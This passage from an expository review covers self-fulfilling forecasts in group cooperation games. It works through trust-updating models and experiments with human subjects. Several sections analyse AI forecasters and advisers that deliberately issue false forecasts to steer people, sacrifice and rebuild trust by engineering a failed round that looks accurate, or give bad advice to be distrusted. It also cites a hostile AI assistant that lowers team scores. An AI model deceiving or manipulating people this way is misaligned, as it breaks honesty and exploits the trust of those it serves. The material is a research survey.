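If trust starts above 0.375, the forecast is more accurate than the members' own expectation, so trust rises, which makes the next identical forecast more accurate. Eventually members give everything they have and the forecaster is exactly right. If trust starts below 0.375, the same forecaster looks worse every round and loses all influence. The two groups hear the same announcements but end up with opposite views of the forecaster, only because one group trusted it slightly more at the start.

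This loop happens to make everyone better off, while the one in the chain leads everyone to defect. Neither record shows whether the forecaster knew anything about the members.

### What a careful member would count as evidence

Ines has good reason to trust the forecaster more when predicting what Tom and Ravi will do after the next announcement, because the last round shows that they follow the forecaster. But it is little evidence of whether the forecaster can judge what people would do on their own, and she would need to know that before relying on the forecaster in a group that does not yet trust it.

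Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, gives a way to separate these questions. An observation supports a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the support. Kopec argues that both probabilities must account for the prediction having been announced. If the announcement makes the event certain whether or not the hypothesis is true, the ratio is 1 and the event provides no evidence. In the chain, Ines should therefore not raise her opinion of the forecaster's skill, because Tom and Ravi would have defected after that announcement whether or not the forecaster knew anything about them.

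When an announcement makes an event more likely without guaranteeing it, the event can be stronger or weaker evidence for the forecaster's hypothesis than if nobody had heard the forecast. In Kopec's example, three voters choose between two candidates, X and Y, by tossing coins. An analyst hypothesizes that the first voter will choose X, and so predicts that X will win. If nobody hears the prediction, X wins with probability 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false, so a win for X supports the hypothesis with a likelihood ratio of 3.

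Suppose the second voter hears the prediction and therefore votes for X. X is then certain to win if the hypothesis is true and has an even chance if it is false, so the ratio falls to 2. If the announcement instead makes X certain to win only when the hypothesis is false, the ratio is 3/4, and the predicted win counts against the hypothesis. If it does so only when the hypothesis is true, the ratio rises to 4.

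A careful member would therefore give the most weight to successes that the forecaster could not have caused. For example, the forecaster can write down a forecast that nobody reads until everyone has chosen. Suppose a skilled forecaster gets 90 per cent of these sealed forecasts right and an unskilled one gets 50 per cent. Suppose also that, because members follow public forecasts, these come true 98 per cent of the time for the skilled forecaster and 95 per cent for the unskilled one. One sealed success is then as strong evidence of skill as about 19 public successes. But sealed forecasts do not test whether the forecaster can predict how people will respond to an announcement.

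Rounds in which members had little trust are also informative. In the chain, Tom defects in response to a forecast of universal defection only if his trust is at least 0.25. If his trust is lower, and Ines or Ravi also has too little trust to respond to the forecast, the forecast does not determine their choices. The Bayesian update does not distinguish these rounds from rounds in which the forecast did influence choices, and a member whose trust is already high counts each correct forecast in full.

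A warning of a traffic jam may turn out wrong because drivers listened to it, as TrafficMaster claimed in 1998, so the error is weak evidence against the forecaster's skill. A jam that forms despite a widely believed warning is stronger evidence of skill than one that forms without a warning. Góis and colleagues mention that pandemic forecasts can lose public trust when people respond to them and the predicted spread does not happen.

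### Expectations that never learn and motives nobody suspects

Members in the model of Góis and colleagues revise their trust but never their own expectation, so they always judge the forecaster against the same belief, however often that belief is wrong. For example, suppose exactly one of Ines's two neighbours cooperates in every round. Ines always expects 0.8 from each, while the forecaster always announces 0.7. Each round multiplies the odds in the forecaster's favour by 0.21/0.16, or about 1.31, and after 11 rounds her trust has risen from 0.5 to more than 0.95. Her trust rises even though the forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points every time, because her own expectation is wrong by 30.

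If Ines had learned from the same rounds to expect 0.5, the forecaster would lose her trust instead. Each round would multiply the odds by 0.21/0.25 = 0.84, and her trust would fall from 0.5 to below 0.05 in 17 rounds. Learning would also limit how much trust a forecaster gains by correctly predicting surprising outcomes. Under the fixed expectation, a forecaster who announces universal defection every round gets 25 times better odds each time it comes true, even though the outcome should no longer be surprising by the tenth such round.

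The members also cannot suspect that the forecaster chose a forecast for its effect. Suppose Ines adds this as a third possibility. Before the round in the chain, she gives a probability of 0.4 to the forecaster knowing what people will do, 0.1 to it choosing forecasts for their effect, and 0.5 to her own expectation being right. In either of the first two cases, she expects Tom and Ravi to defect after the announcement, but if her own expectation is right, the probability of this is only 0.04.

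When both defect, the probability that the forecaster is knowledgeable rises to 0.77, and the probability that it is steering the group rises from 0.1 to 0.19. The forecaster is still four times as likely to be knowledgeable as to be steering the group, as it was before the round. More correct forecasts of this kind would almost rule out Ines's own expectation but leave that ratio unchanged. To tell a knowledgeable forecaster from a manipulative one, she would need evidence from outside the record, such as who pays the forecaster or what it announces when it has nothing to gain.

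## How a forecaster can steer a group and stay believed

A forecaster needs members' trust to help a group succeed, but the forecasts that bring about success can be false, and false forecasts reduce trust. Góis and colleagues trained neural networks to manage this trade-off over a repeated game. They assumed that the forecaster has an accurate model of how members choose and how their trust changes, so it can calculate in advance how much trust each forecast will lose.

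### What a forecast changes now and later

Training adjusts a neural network in many small steps. Each step follows the gradient, which measures how much the result would change if each of the network's adjustable numbers changed slightly. Suppose the network is trained to increase total cooperation over the whole game. The gradient helps only if choices change gradually, so suppose also that members become steadily more likely to cooperate as their chance of being pivotal rises, instead of switching abruptly at c/r.

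A forecast affects cooperation in the current round by changing a member's chance of being pivotal. It affects later rounds by changing the member's trust. If subscripts number the rounds, the chance of being pivotal in round 1 is

p₁ = τ₁·g(ŷ₁) + (1 − τ₁)·g(α).

A small change in the forecast ŷ₁ changes this chance at the rate

τ₁ · ∂g(ŷ₁)/∂ŷ₁.

This is the steering part of the gradient. It is proportional to trust, so halving a member's trust halves the forecaster's immediate influence.

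In round 2, the first forecast matters only through the trust it has left behind. Holding the choices in round 1 fixed, a small change in ŷ₁ changes p₂ at the rate

[g(ŷ₂) − g(α)] · ∂τ₂/∂ŷ₁.

This part reflects accuracy, because a forecast closer to what happened raises trust, τ₂. The expression in brackets gives the value of that extra trust by comparing the member's chance of being pivotal under the next forecast with the chance under their own expectation. A forecaster that cares only about cooperation values accuracy only for this effect on trust.

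The Bayesian update from the previous section gives

∂τ₂/∂ŷ₁ = τ₂(1 − τ₂) · ∂ln L(ŷ₁)/∂ŷ₁.

The factor τ₂(1 − τ₂) is largest when trust is 0.5 and close to zero when trust is near 0 or 1. A forecaster with almost complete trust therefore loses little from a small error. If trust is almost zero, both parts of the gradient nearly vanish, and training can stall because small changes to the forecast make almost no difference.

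Suppose Ines has a trust weight of 0.5 and expects Tom and Ravi each to cooperate with probability 0.8. The forecaster announces a probability of 1 for Ravi and 0.3 for Tom, and both then cooperate. Announcing one percentage point less for Tom would have raised Ines's chance of being pivotal by half a point, but lowered her trust after the round by about 0.7 points. Her chance of being pivotal is 0.70 under the forecast and 0.32 under her own expectations, so if the forecaster repeats the forecast in the next round, each point of trust lost lowers that chance by 0.38 points. The lower figure for Tom would therefore raise her chance of being pivotal by 0.5 points now and reduce it by about 0.28 points in the next round, with further losses after that.

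### When it pays to be wrong

The expression in brackets is negative when the next forecast gives a member less reason to cooperate than their own expectation does. More trust would then reduce cooperation, and Góis and colleagues point out that the gradient therefore favours inaccurate forecasts, which lead members to ignore the forecaster.

An untrained neural network often gives everyone a probability of about 0.5. If Tom in the three-person chain believed that figure for Ines, his chance of being pivotal would drop from 0.8 to 0.5, so each point of his trust lowers that chance by 0.3 points. The accuracy part of the gradient then moves the forecast for Ines away from what she actually does. Ines has a 0.32 chance of being pivotal under her own expectation and 0.5 under the forecast, so the forecaster gains by keeping her trust and has an incentive to be right about Tom and Ravi.

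A forecast above 0.8 for Ines would make Tom's and Ravi's trust useful again, and the steering part pushes the forecast up. But when Ines cooperates, the accuracy part pushes it down, and a method that takes small steps can end at a forecast that is ignored. In the chain, Tom and Ravi then cooperate while Ines defects, and only Ines's group succeeds.

In simulations, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found that a robot advising one person can have an incentive to make that person distrust it. The two search 15 sites for threats, and at each site the robot recommends either wearing heavy protective gear or leaving it off. In one version, a person who distrusts the robot does the opposite of what it recommends, so the robot can steer the person through either trust or distrust. When trust is near the middle, the robot gives bad advice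 to lower it. Lowering trust is quicker than raising it in this model because a failure counts twice as much as a success.

In another version, a person who distrusts the robot ignores it and uses their own judgement, as members do in the model of Góis and colleagues. The robot then has no reason to lower trust, because it treats its own information as better than the person's. When Guo and colleagues reversed that assumption, the robot preferred to be distrusted.

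Their remedy was a bonus for gaining trust that shrinks as the mission goes on. The bonus barely increased the mission's combined loss from injuries and time when trust started at 0.67. When trust started at 0.33 and the person really did the opposite of the advice, it raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 but increased that loss by about 8 per cent. A similar bonus could stop a forecaster from trying to be ignored in a group game. However, it would also discourage forecasts that lose trust but make the group succeed, and in the chain every successful forecast loses trust.

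### Steering the middle of the chain

Góis and colleagues use the chain to show how a forecaster can sacrifice trust and then regain it. The numbers are the same as in the previous section, so members cooperate if their chance of being pivotal is above 0.6.

Without a forecaster, only Ines defects, and welfare is 140. It would be 210 if she also cooperated. The forecaster therefore needs to persuade Ines to cooperate without discouraging the other two from cooperating.

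With a trust weight of 0.5, the forecast must put Ines's chance of being pivotal above 0.88, since 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.60. The least extreme way to persuade her is to announce that Ravi will certainly cooperate and that Tom will cooperate with probability just under 0.12. The forecaster also announces that Ines will cooperate, which keeps Tom and Ravi willing, and all three cooperate.

Ines has now seen Tom do something to which the forecaster gave a probability of only 0.12. Her own estimate was 0.64, so her trust in the forecaster falls to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.64), or about 0.16. The forecaster cannot persuade her again until her trust is back above about 0.41.

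To regain Ines's trust, the forecaster announces that everyone will defect. Tom and Ravi now trust it slightly more, at 0.56, because it was right about Ines. Their chance of being pivotal is now 0.44 × 0.8, or about 0.36, so they defect, and Ines defects too. Ines had given two defections a probability of only 0.04, so her trust rises from 0.158 to 0.158/(0.158 + 0.842 × 0.04), or about 0.82, which is enough for three more successes.

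| Round | Forecast for Tom | Forecast for Ravi | What all three do | Welfare | Ines's trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just under 0.12 | 1 | Cooperate | 210 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Defect | 150 | 0.82 |
| 3 | Just under 0.34 | 1 | Cooperate | 210 | 0.71 |
| 4 | Just under 0.29 | 1 | Cooperate | 210 | 0.53 |
| 5 | Just under 0.15 | 1 | Cooperate | 210 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | Defect | 150 | 0.87 |

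This forecaster causes a failed round to look accurate. Tom and Ravi would have cooperated in round 2 if the forecaster had said nothing. The announcement stopped them, and all three members then counted the result in the forecaster's favour.

The forecaster still helps the members. Welfare averages 198 over the first five rounds, compared with 140 without a forecaster and 150 with one that always announces universal defection. Even in the failed rounds, total welfare is slightly higher than in rounds without a forecaster, because Tom and Ravi do not contribute to groups that would fail anyway. But Ines does worse in those rounds, because she expects only 50 points when nobody cooperates and would have had 100 if Tom and Ravi had cooperated without her.

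The forecaster could also rebuild trust without causing a failure. It could correctly announce that Tom and Ravi will both cooperate, while forecasting a high enough probability of Ines cooperating to keep the two men willing to do so. But Ines already expected them to cooperate, so each correct forecast multiplies the odds in the forecaster's favour by only 1.56. After round 1, three such rounds would bring her trust to about 0.42, barely enough for one more success.

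The forecaster cannot persuade Ines to cooperate and gain her trust in the same round, whatever numbers it chooses. Her own estimate of her chance of being pivotal is too low, so the forecast must put the probability of exactly one other cooperator above 0.6. That leaves less than 0.4 for both others cooperating, which is what happens, while her own estimate for that outcome is 0.64. Each success therefore multiplies the odds in the forecaster's favour by less than 0.625 (0.4/0.64), however much she trusts it beforehand. Universal defection multiplies them by 25, so in the long run the forecaster cannot average as many as seven successes for each failed round.

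The cycle also depends on members who do not look for patterns. Tom cooperates whenever the forecaster puts his chance of cooperating between 10 and 35 per cent. A member who checked those rounds separately would soon see that a low forecast for Tom means he will cooperate. Ines keeps only one trust weight, so the correct forecasts of defection cancel out the wrong forecasts about Tom.

### How far ahead the forecaster looks

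Góis and colleagues show that the forecaster's best plan in the chain depends on the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the next round counts compared with the current one. With a discount factor of 0.5, a success in the next round is worth half as much as a success now, and a success two rounds away is worth a quarter as much.

With a discount factor of 0, the forecaster should take the success in round 1, whatever that does to trust. A more patient forecaster might begin with a failed round instead. If it announces universal defection at the start, Ines's trust rises to 0.96, which is enough for success in each of the next six rounds. Over the same seven rounds, the plan in the table gives five successes, because it fails in rounds 2 and 6.

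Let d be the discount factor. Starting with a success gains one success in round 1 but loses one in round 2 and another in round 6. The two lost successes are worth d and d⁵ at the start of the game, so starting with a failure is better when d + d⁵ is greater than 1, which happens when d is above about 0.75. Together they are worth about 1.5 immediate successes when d is 0.9, but only about half of one when d is 0.5.

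The length of the game also matters. In the last round, the forecaster has no further use for trust, so it has no reason to cause a failure or protect its record. It can forecast that Tom has no chance of cooperating, even though Ines will never believe it again. A forecaster that expects to face the same group indefinitely has to keep enough trust for the next round.

Planning for the long term does not necessarily make a steering forecaster more honest. Under the patient plan in the chain, the forecaster first talks the group out of cooperation that would otherwise have happened, so that its later false forecasts will work.

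### Steering within members' tolerance

The forecaster has to keep repairing its record because Ines compares it with her own expectation. In Shakarami and colleagues' model, a regulator can steer electric-car owners indefinitely while their trust only rises, because owners forgive any error smaller than their tolerance.

The regulator wants the owners' total demand for electricity to reach a target. It raises its price forecast when demand is above the target and lowers it when demand is below. It only has to watch total demand and keep the forecast close enough to the usual price that no owner's trust falls. It does not need to know how much each owner wants to charge or how strongly each one responds to prices. Shakarami and colleagues prove that all the owners then come to trust the regulator fully within a finite time, and that total demand converges to the target if the target is reachable.

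Suppose 100 owners would each charge 50 kilowatt-hours if electricity were free, and 1 kilowatt-hour less for each cent added to the price. At the usual price of 20 cents, total demand is 3,000 kilowatt-hours. If the regulator can safely announce any price that differs from the usual one by less than 2 cents, as in the earlier example, it can move demand to any level between about 2,800 and 3,200 once the owners fully trust it. If it aims for 2,500, demand will fall only to about 2,800.

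This method requires the first forecast to be inside the safe range. Shakarami and colleagues also describe a softer version that can start anywhere and pulls the forecast towards the safe range. If the pull is strong enough, the owners still come to trust the regulator fully. In both versions the regulator needs a cautious estimate of the strictest owner's tolerance. If the estimate is too low, the regulator can't move demand as far, and it can lose some owners' trust if the estimate is too high.

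In the chain, small forecasting errors would not be enough to make Ines cooperate. Even if she trusted the forecaster completely, she would cooperate only if it gave one of the others a less than 40 per cent chance of cooperating. That person then cooperates, so the forecast is wrong by more than 60 percentage points. Car owners respond a little to a small change in price, whereas Ines has to change her mind completely about whether the group needs her. Forgiving a forecaster's small errors therefore best protects its ability to steer a group when people respond gradually.

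### Simulations with 20 people

Góis and colleagues tested steering over 20 rounds in scale-free networks of 20 people, the setting in which forecasters trained only for accuracy had produced very little cooperation at most values of the required share T. They compared the forecasters' accuracy with the number of successful groups at different values of T. This number does not measure welfare because it does not subtract the costs that cooperators pay.

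Forecasters trained for success as well as accuracy achieved better combinations of the two, although few groups succeeded when the required share was just below 1. For a required share of 0.5, the researchers also mapped the best combinations their forecasters could reach. The chain is a small example of this trade-off. Suppose a forecast counts as correct if it gives more than a 50 per cent chance to what the person does. A forecaster that always announces that everyone will defect is then right about everyone, and welfare is 150 per round. The forecaster in the table is right 11 times out of 15 in the first five rounds, and welfare averages 198. Which forecaster is better depends on how much one values accuracy for its own sake.

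The neural network's design made a large difference. The graph neural network that failed to promote cooperation on its own could not have persuaded Ines in the chain either, because Tom and Ravi have identical positions and histories, so it would always give them the same forecast. A forecaster needs a way to treat them differently, such as a separate set of adjustable numbers for each person.

In another test, Góis and colleagues made the forecaster ignore how its forecasts affect trust. Cooperation peaked at about 0.4 and then fell to about 0.1. In the chain, a forecaster that ignored trust would announce that Tom will certainly defect and Ravi will certainly cooperate, because this gives Ines the strongest reason to cooperate. Tom would cooperate anyway, Ines's trust would fall to zero, and the forecaster would never persuade her again. The test is good evidence that, in this model, a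 forecaster has to plan for trust to sustain cooperation.

The results probably overstate what a forecaster could achieve in practice. Góis and colleagues report the best results reached at any point during training, not the results at the end. If training is noisy, the best of many versions will look better than a typical one. For example, if the success rates of 100 independent versions averaged 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would usually score about 62 per cent, partly by luck. Researchers can go back to that version in a simulation, but a forecaster learning from a real group could not replay the rounds in which its earlier versions lost trust.

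A more serious limitation is that the method assumes knowledge of how group members behave, as Góis and colleagues state. The training calculates the effect of every forecast from the exact rule by which simulated people choose actions and update their trust. The simulations therefore show that steering is possible when the forecaster has a correct model of the group, but not how well it works when the model is wrong.

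### When the forecaster misjudges trust

A small error in the forecaster's estimate of one player's trust can greatly reduce the other players' trust. Suppose that Ines's trust is 0.45 when the forecaster believes it is 0.5. The forecaster gives Tom a probability just under 0.12, as before, but Ines's chance of being pivotal is now about 0.57 and she defects. Tom and Ravi cooperate, and both see that the forecaster was wrong about Ines. If it announced that she was certain to cooperate, their trust drops to zero permanently. If it announced a 99 per cent chance, their trust drops from 0.5 to about 0.05.

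The forecaster could leave a safety margin by giving Tom a chance of only 0.05. That would persuade Ines at either level of trust, but it would also reduce her trust more. If her trust was 0.5, it would fall to about 0.07, and a round of universal defection would restore it to only 0.66 instead of 0.82.

A forecaster could instead try to estimate trust from what people do. Brown, Nadendla and Das (2025), in *Iterative Recommendations based on Monte Carlo Sampling and Trust Estimation*, propose a way for a navigation system to do this. The system recommends routes that reduce congestion, while the driver wants the fastest route. Like the car owners, the driver averages the system's figure with their own, weighted by trust. The driver can reject up to three recommendations, and the system revises its estimate of the driver's trust after each response.

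In simulations on a road network based on Sioux Falls, the system first guessed that the driver's trust was 0.5. The error in its estimate sometimes grew at first but approached zero after about forty interactions. That number is weak evidence about real drivers, because for this test Brown and colleagues made both the driver's trust and the system's estimate a thousand times more responsive than in their comparisons of different route planners. The system also knew the driver's own travel-time estimates and decision rule, so trust was the main thing it had to learn.

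The benefit depended on how much the driver initially trusted the system. In a two-route network based on Manhattan, the method cut the driver's average travel time by about 6 per cent compared with the next-best planner when initial trust was complete. When initial trust was 0.25, the difference was less than half a per cent. The simulations involve only one driver at a time. Brown and colleagues leave for future work both groups of drivers and the question of when dishonest recommendations would reduce congestion.

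Estimating trust is harder in the chain because each test lowers the trust it measures. If the forecaster gives Tom a chance just under 0.12 and Ines cooperates, it learns that her trust was at least about 0.5. But if her trust was 0.6, it has now fallen to about 0.22. If she defects, her trust may be low, but she would also defect with a trust of 0.5 if she expected each of the others to cooperate with probability 0.85 instead of 0.8. The forecaster would need several rounds to tell these cases apart, and her trust would change in each round.

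Some approaches avoid this problem by assuming that good advice builds trust. *Minimax-optimal trust-aware multi-armed bandits* (2024) studies an adviser who repeatedly recommends one of several options without knowing which is best. The person being advised has a list of approved options, hidden from the adviser, and trusts the adviser more after each recommendation that is on it. The model assumes that the best option is on the list, so trust rises as the adviser learns which option is best and recommends it. In the chain, however, the forecasts that make all three groups succeed also make Ines trust the forecaster less.

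In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) fitted models of trust to the behaviour of 75 real people in teams of three, and found that a hostile AI assistant using such models could lower the teams' scores. Learned models of trust can therefore be accurate enough to influence real groups, for harmful purposes as well as helpful ones.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimated trust from the actions of 16 people who worked with a delivery robot in an online experiment. The model treats trust as a hidden state, either low or high, that affects what a person does. It estimated a 94 per cent probability that a participant started with low trust. The researchers suggest that the participants' age and the robot's failures during practice may explain this. They fitted one model to all the data, so the result describes a typical participant and does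 not show how much people differ.

If all three members of the chain start with trust of only 0.1, the forecaster cannot persuade Ines to cooperate. It cannot persuade Tom and Ravi to defect either, since that requires trust above 0.25. It has to begin by correctly announcing what they will do anyway, with Tom and Ravi cooperating and Ines defecting. Tom and Ravi had expected Ines to cooperate, so the correct forecast raises their trust to about 0.36. In round 2, the forecaster can make everyone defect by predicting it, which raises Ines's trust to about 0.81. It can then bring about full cooperation in round 3.

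## What experiments show about people who are told what others will do

In the models so far, members respond to a forecast because a rule makes them. Real people may ignore a forecast, misread it or respond to something else in the announcement. A forecast can work through expectations only if what people expect others to give affects what they give themselves.

### Do expectations change what people give?

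People who expect generosity from others usually give more themselves, but their expectations may not be the cause. Generous people may assume that others are like them, or something else may change both expectations and giving. In *The role of personality beliefs and "small talk" in strategic behaviour*, people who made small talk expected a partner to give 13 experimental pounds and gave 12.6, while the control group expected 10.3 and gave 9.8. Small talk could have raised gifts by raising expectations or by making people like their partners more.

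A better test changes only the expectation. *Instrumenting Beliefs in Threshold Public Goods* (de Oliveira, Spraggon and Denny, 2016) reports an online experiment that did this with 1,447 people in groups of four. Each person had 10 cents and could give any whole number of cents to the group. If the group gave at least 20 cents, every member received 20 cents on top of what they had kept. If it gave less, the gifts were lost. Before choosing, some people saw what ten earlier players had given. They knew that none of the ten was in their group, so the information could affect their gift only by changing what they expected of others.

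People expected about 0.28 cents more from each group member for each extra cent in the average gift they saw. Each extra cent they expected for this reason raised their own gift by about 0.65 cents. A simple comparison of gifts and expectations gives a similar figure, 0.70, and the researchers found no sign that people were merely projecting their own plans onto others. In another version, 438 people chose once without the information and again after seeing it. Each extra cent they expected then raised their second gift by 0.45 cents, and their first choice had about as much effect.

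Expectations affect gifts, but not as the pivotal rule predicts. The table compares the estimated gifts with what a selfish player would give if certain of the others' gifts.

| Expected gift from each of the three others | Selfish player's best gift | Estimated actual gift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 0 | 3.5 |
| 4 cents | 8 | 4.8 |
| 5 cents | 5 | 5.5 |
| 6 cents | 2 | 6.1 |
| 8 cents | 0 | 7.4 |

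A selfish player gives nothing if the others give 2 cents or 8 cents each, because the player's gift can't change the result. The participants instead gave more when they expected others to give more, like the conditional cooperators in the linear game. An overly optimistic forecast could therefore make people like these more generous, even though it would make selfish members defect.

The amounts were tiny, so giving cost people little. People who are unsure what others will do also have some reason to give, however much or little they expect from them, and de Oliveira and colleagues say the straight-line relationship is only approximate. Even so, the gap between the last two columns is large when people expect 8 cents from each of the others.

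The two estimates can be combined to gauge how much a public forecast might change the gifts it predicts. If people treated a forecast of the average gift like the information about earlier players, raising the forecast by one cent would raise gifts by about 0.18 cents (0.28 × 0.65). A single forecast, a little under 6 cents, would then be accurate, and announcing 8 cents instead of 2 would raise the average gift by only about 1.1 cents. People might respond more strongly to a forecast about their own group than to figures from strangers.

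### Levels of giving that sustain themselves

An average response can hide large differences between people. Wolff (2025), in *Predicting voluntary contributions by "revealed-preference Nash-equilibrium"*, starts from what each person says they would give in response to every possible gift by the others. Two people's gifts form an equilibrium if each person is giving what they said they would give in response to the other's gift, so neither wants to change. This equilibrium is based on people's stated responses, not on the assumption that they care only about money.

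Wolff illustrates this with four people who play in pairs and can each give 0, 1 or 2. Two of them match whatever their partner gives, one always gives 0, and one matches gifts only up to 1. Two full matchers paired together can settle on 0, 1 or 2, and Wolff assumes that they reach the level that is best for both. If each type can meet any type, including its own, the method predicts gifts of 0 in about 44 per cent of cases, 1 in 31 per cent and 2 in 25 per cent.

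Wolff tested predictions of this kind on eight data sets from one-round games, using stated responses from a different group of people. These predictions were more accurate than those of other models of social preferences, particularly in two-player games. This is surprising because in seven of the eight data sets the players knew nothing about each other's preferences.

When several levels of giving could sustain themselves as equilibria, people most often chose the one that was best for everyone, but many chose in other ways. Wolff concludes that people could solve many public-goods problems if they agreed beforehand on how to choose among the equilibria. A forecaster could provide that agreement by announcing one of the levels, but Wolff did not test whether people follow such announcements. Two people who match each other's gifts would also fulfil a forecast that both will give nothing.

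### How quickly expectations change

In the model of Góis and colleagues, members never revise their expectations, however often these prove wrong. Brañas-Garza and Espinosa (2008), in *Unraveling Public Good Games*, found something close to this among 48 students in Granada. The students played five rounds of a linear public-goods game in groups of four, and each had 100 coins per round. Afterwards they guessed the average contribution of all 48 students in each round and could earn up to €20 for an exact answer.

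Average gifts fell from 31 coins in the third round to 18 in the fourth. The students had just seen how their own groups behaved, yet 25 of the 48 guessed that gifts had not fallen towards the end. On average, the guesses were 13 coins too high for the fourth round and 9 for the fifth. Brañas-Garza and Espinosa modelled each guess as a mixture of a prior belief and what the student had seen, and found that what the student had seen had a weight of only 10 to 15 per cent.

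That weight probably exaggerates how stubborn people are. The students saw results from only one group of four but had to guess the average for twelve groups, so some caution was reasonable. The statistical model also counts anything that made a student's guesses consistently high or low as a prior belief.

*Genetic Susceptibility for Individual Cooperation Preferences* reports much faster learning in a ten-round game. People's initial expectations still influenced their expectations in the second round but had no detectable effect in the third and fourth. Perhaps people learn quickly about the group they are playing with but slowly about people in general. If so, the model's fixed expectations are least realistic when a forecaster addresses the same group repeatedly.

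### Computer players who did not exist

In *Inducing a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy in Public Goods Games*, Brañas-Garza, Fatás and Guillén (2006) tried to create cooperation with an announcement. Groups of four at the University of Valencia played a linear public-goods game for ten periods. In each period, every player had 50 euro cents and chose how many to put into a common account. The experimenters doubled the account and divided it equally, so each cent given returned half a cent to every member. Players saw the four contributions in order of size, without names. After the tenth period, the experimenters unexpectedly restarted the game for ten more periods with the same groups.

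Six groups played this game without any announcement. Another nine read that a computer had chosen how many computer players their group had, from zero to three. A computer player would give 45 to 50 cents in the first period and keep doing so as long as everyone else gave at least 45. If anyone gave less, it would give only 0 to 5 cents from then on. Game theorists call this kind of strategy a grim trigger. In fact, all the players in these nine groups were human.

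Believing the announcement gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. If all four players give 45 cents, each ends the period with 95 cents. A player who gives nothing while the other three give 45 ends with 117.5, but would then earn only about 50 in each later period if cooperation collapsed. A selfish player therefore earns more by cooperating until shortly before the end. A player who knows there are no computer players has the same reason to cooperate if the others still believe there are.

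All 36 people who read the announcement gave at least 45 cents in the first period, compared with an average of about half the endowment in the groups that did not read it. Four of the nine groups that read it kept every gift at 45 cents or more for eight periods, and three of those did so for nine. Cooperation in the other five broke down between the second and fourth periods.

Brañas-Garza and colleagues report that the announcement raised contributions by 42 per cent over the first ten periods. This figure understates the increase because they divide the estimated effect, 12.4 cents, by their regression constant, 29.5 cents. The constant represents a group without the announcement in a hypothetical period before the first, and it is well above the average contribution because contributions fall from period to period. The individual data show that the 36 people in the groups with the announcement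 gave an average of 28.4 cents, and the estimated effect implies about 16 cents for the other groups. The increase was therefore nearly 80 per cent, and it raised average earnings from about 66 to 78 cents per period.

The paper's introduction also misstates how many people contributed at least 45 cents in the first period after the restart. It gives the number as 51 out of 54, but only 36 people read the announcement, and the individual data show that 33 of them contributed that much. Over the ten periods after the restart, contributions averaged about 30 cents with the announcement and 15 cents without it. One group whose cooperation had broken down in the fourth period before the restart cooperated for nine periods after it.

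By then, people had good reason to doubt the announcement. Players had chosen exactly 45 cents in 43 per cent of their decisions during the first ten periods, whereas a computer player that was still cooperating would have chosen it only one time in six. Three people had seen all their partners break the computer rule in the same period, so they could be certain that there were no computer players. All three still gave at least 45 cents after the restart. Cooperation may have survived because people expected the others to keep following the rule, whether they were computers or people.

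Besides changing beliefs about who was in the group, the announcement described a strategy, set a target of 45 cents and threatened punishment for anyone who gave less. No group received the same rule as a suggestion, without any mention of possible computer players. Brañas-Garza and colleagues acknowledge that announcing the strategy alone might have had a similar effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an announcement can start cooperation than that people need to believe the announcement for it to work.

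The instructions were misleading, though arguably not false. They said that there "might or might not be" computer players, and zero was one of the possible numbers, but participants would naturally assume that some groups had at least one. This differs from the false forecasts in the three-person chain, where the forecaster misrepresents what a named member will do and the error becomes clear in the next round. Here, a single round could rule out a computer player only if all of a player's partners broke the rule at once.

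The sample was also small. The 60 people played in 15 groups, and members of a group influence one another, so the experiment provides only 15 independent observations. The tests for each period appear to treat all 60 people as independent, because the test value for the first period is larger than 15 groups could produce. Even these tests show no significant difference in periods 5 to 9. By then, some of the groups that had read the announcement were giving almost everything and others very little.

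### Which recommendations people follow

In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) tested whether people follow advice on how to coordinate. Their 192 participants played Chicken, a two-person game, with changing partners. If both players cooperate, each gets 7 points. If only one does, the cooperator gets 3 and the defector 9. If both defect, both get nothing. The best reply is therefore to do the opposite of one's partner, as in a threshold game that needs only one cooperator.

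The participants played 20 rounds with private recommendations and 20 without. They knew how likely each pair of recommendations was, and that they were free to ignore them. Each person received one of four types:

- Good: one cooperator and one defector in two thirds of cases, and two cooperators in the rest.
- Alternating: always one cooperator and one defector, with each player equally likely to be the cooperator.
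- Bad: one cooperator and one defector in 80 per cent of cases, and two defectors in the rest.
- Tempting: two cooperators in 80 per cent of cases, and one cooperator and one defector in the rest.

Under the good, alternating and bad types, a player does best by following the recommendation if the partner does too. Game theorists call such a set of recommendations a correlated equilibrium. The tempting type is not one, because a player advised to cooperate, who can be 89 per cent sure that the partner received the same advice, would earn more by defecting.

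| Recommendations | Points each if both always follow | How often people followed | Expected rate if they ignored the advice | Actual average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.3 | 73% | 53% | 5.4 |
| Alternating | 6.0 | 67% | 50% | 5.6 |
| Bad | 4.8 | 54% | 48% | 5.2 |
| Tempting | 6.8 | 60% | 58% | 5.4 |

The expected rates assume that people play the equilibrium in which each player independently cooperates 60 per cent of the time, which gives 5.4 points. Without recommendations, people behaved close to this equilibrium.

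By the last five rounds, participants followed the tempting advice only 51 per cent of the time, even though following it offered the most points. The bad recommendations are more relevant to self-fulfilling forecasts, because a player who trusted the partner to follow them could expect to earn more by following them too. If the partner followed, following instead of doing the opposite earned a player an average of 1.4 more points under the bad recommendations, compared with 1.0 under the good ones. Yet people largely ignored the bad advice, perhaps because they doubted that their partners would follow it.

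A forecaster may therefore find it harder to bring about a harmful equilibrium than the models imply, at least when people can see that it is harmful. These participants knew all the possible recommendations and could work out that following them would leave them worse off on average. Group members who hear only a forecast that everyone will defect can't work this out as easily.

The recommendations' track record mattered less than it does in the models of trust. People were more likely to follow recommendations if doing so had worked well for them before, but past success explained very little of the variation in their choices. They stuck with following or ignoring the advice 65 per cent of the time after a choice that turned out to be the best reply, and 61 per cent of the time after one that did not. The recommendations did not clearly improve results either, since the differences in average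 points between the four types were not statistically significant.

### Polls that reveal a close contest

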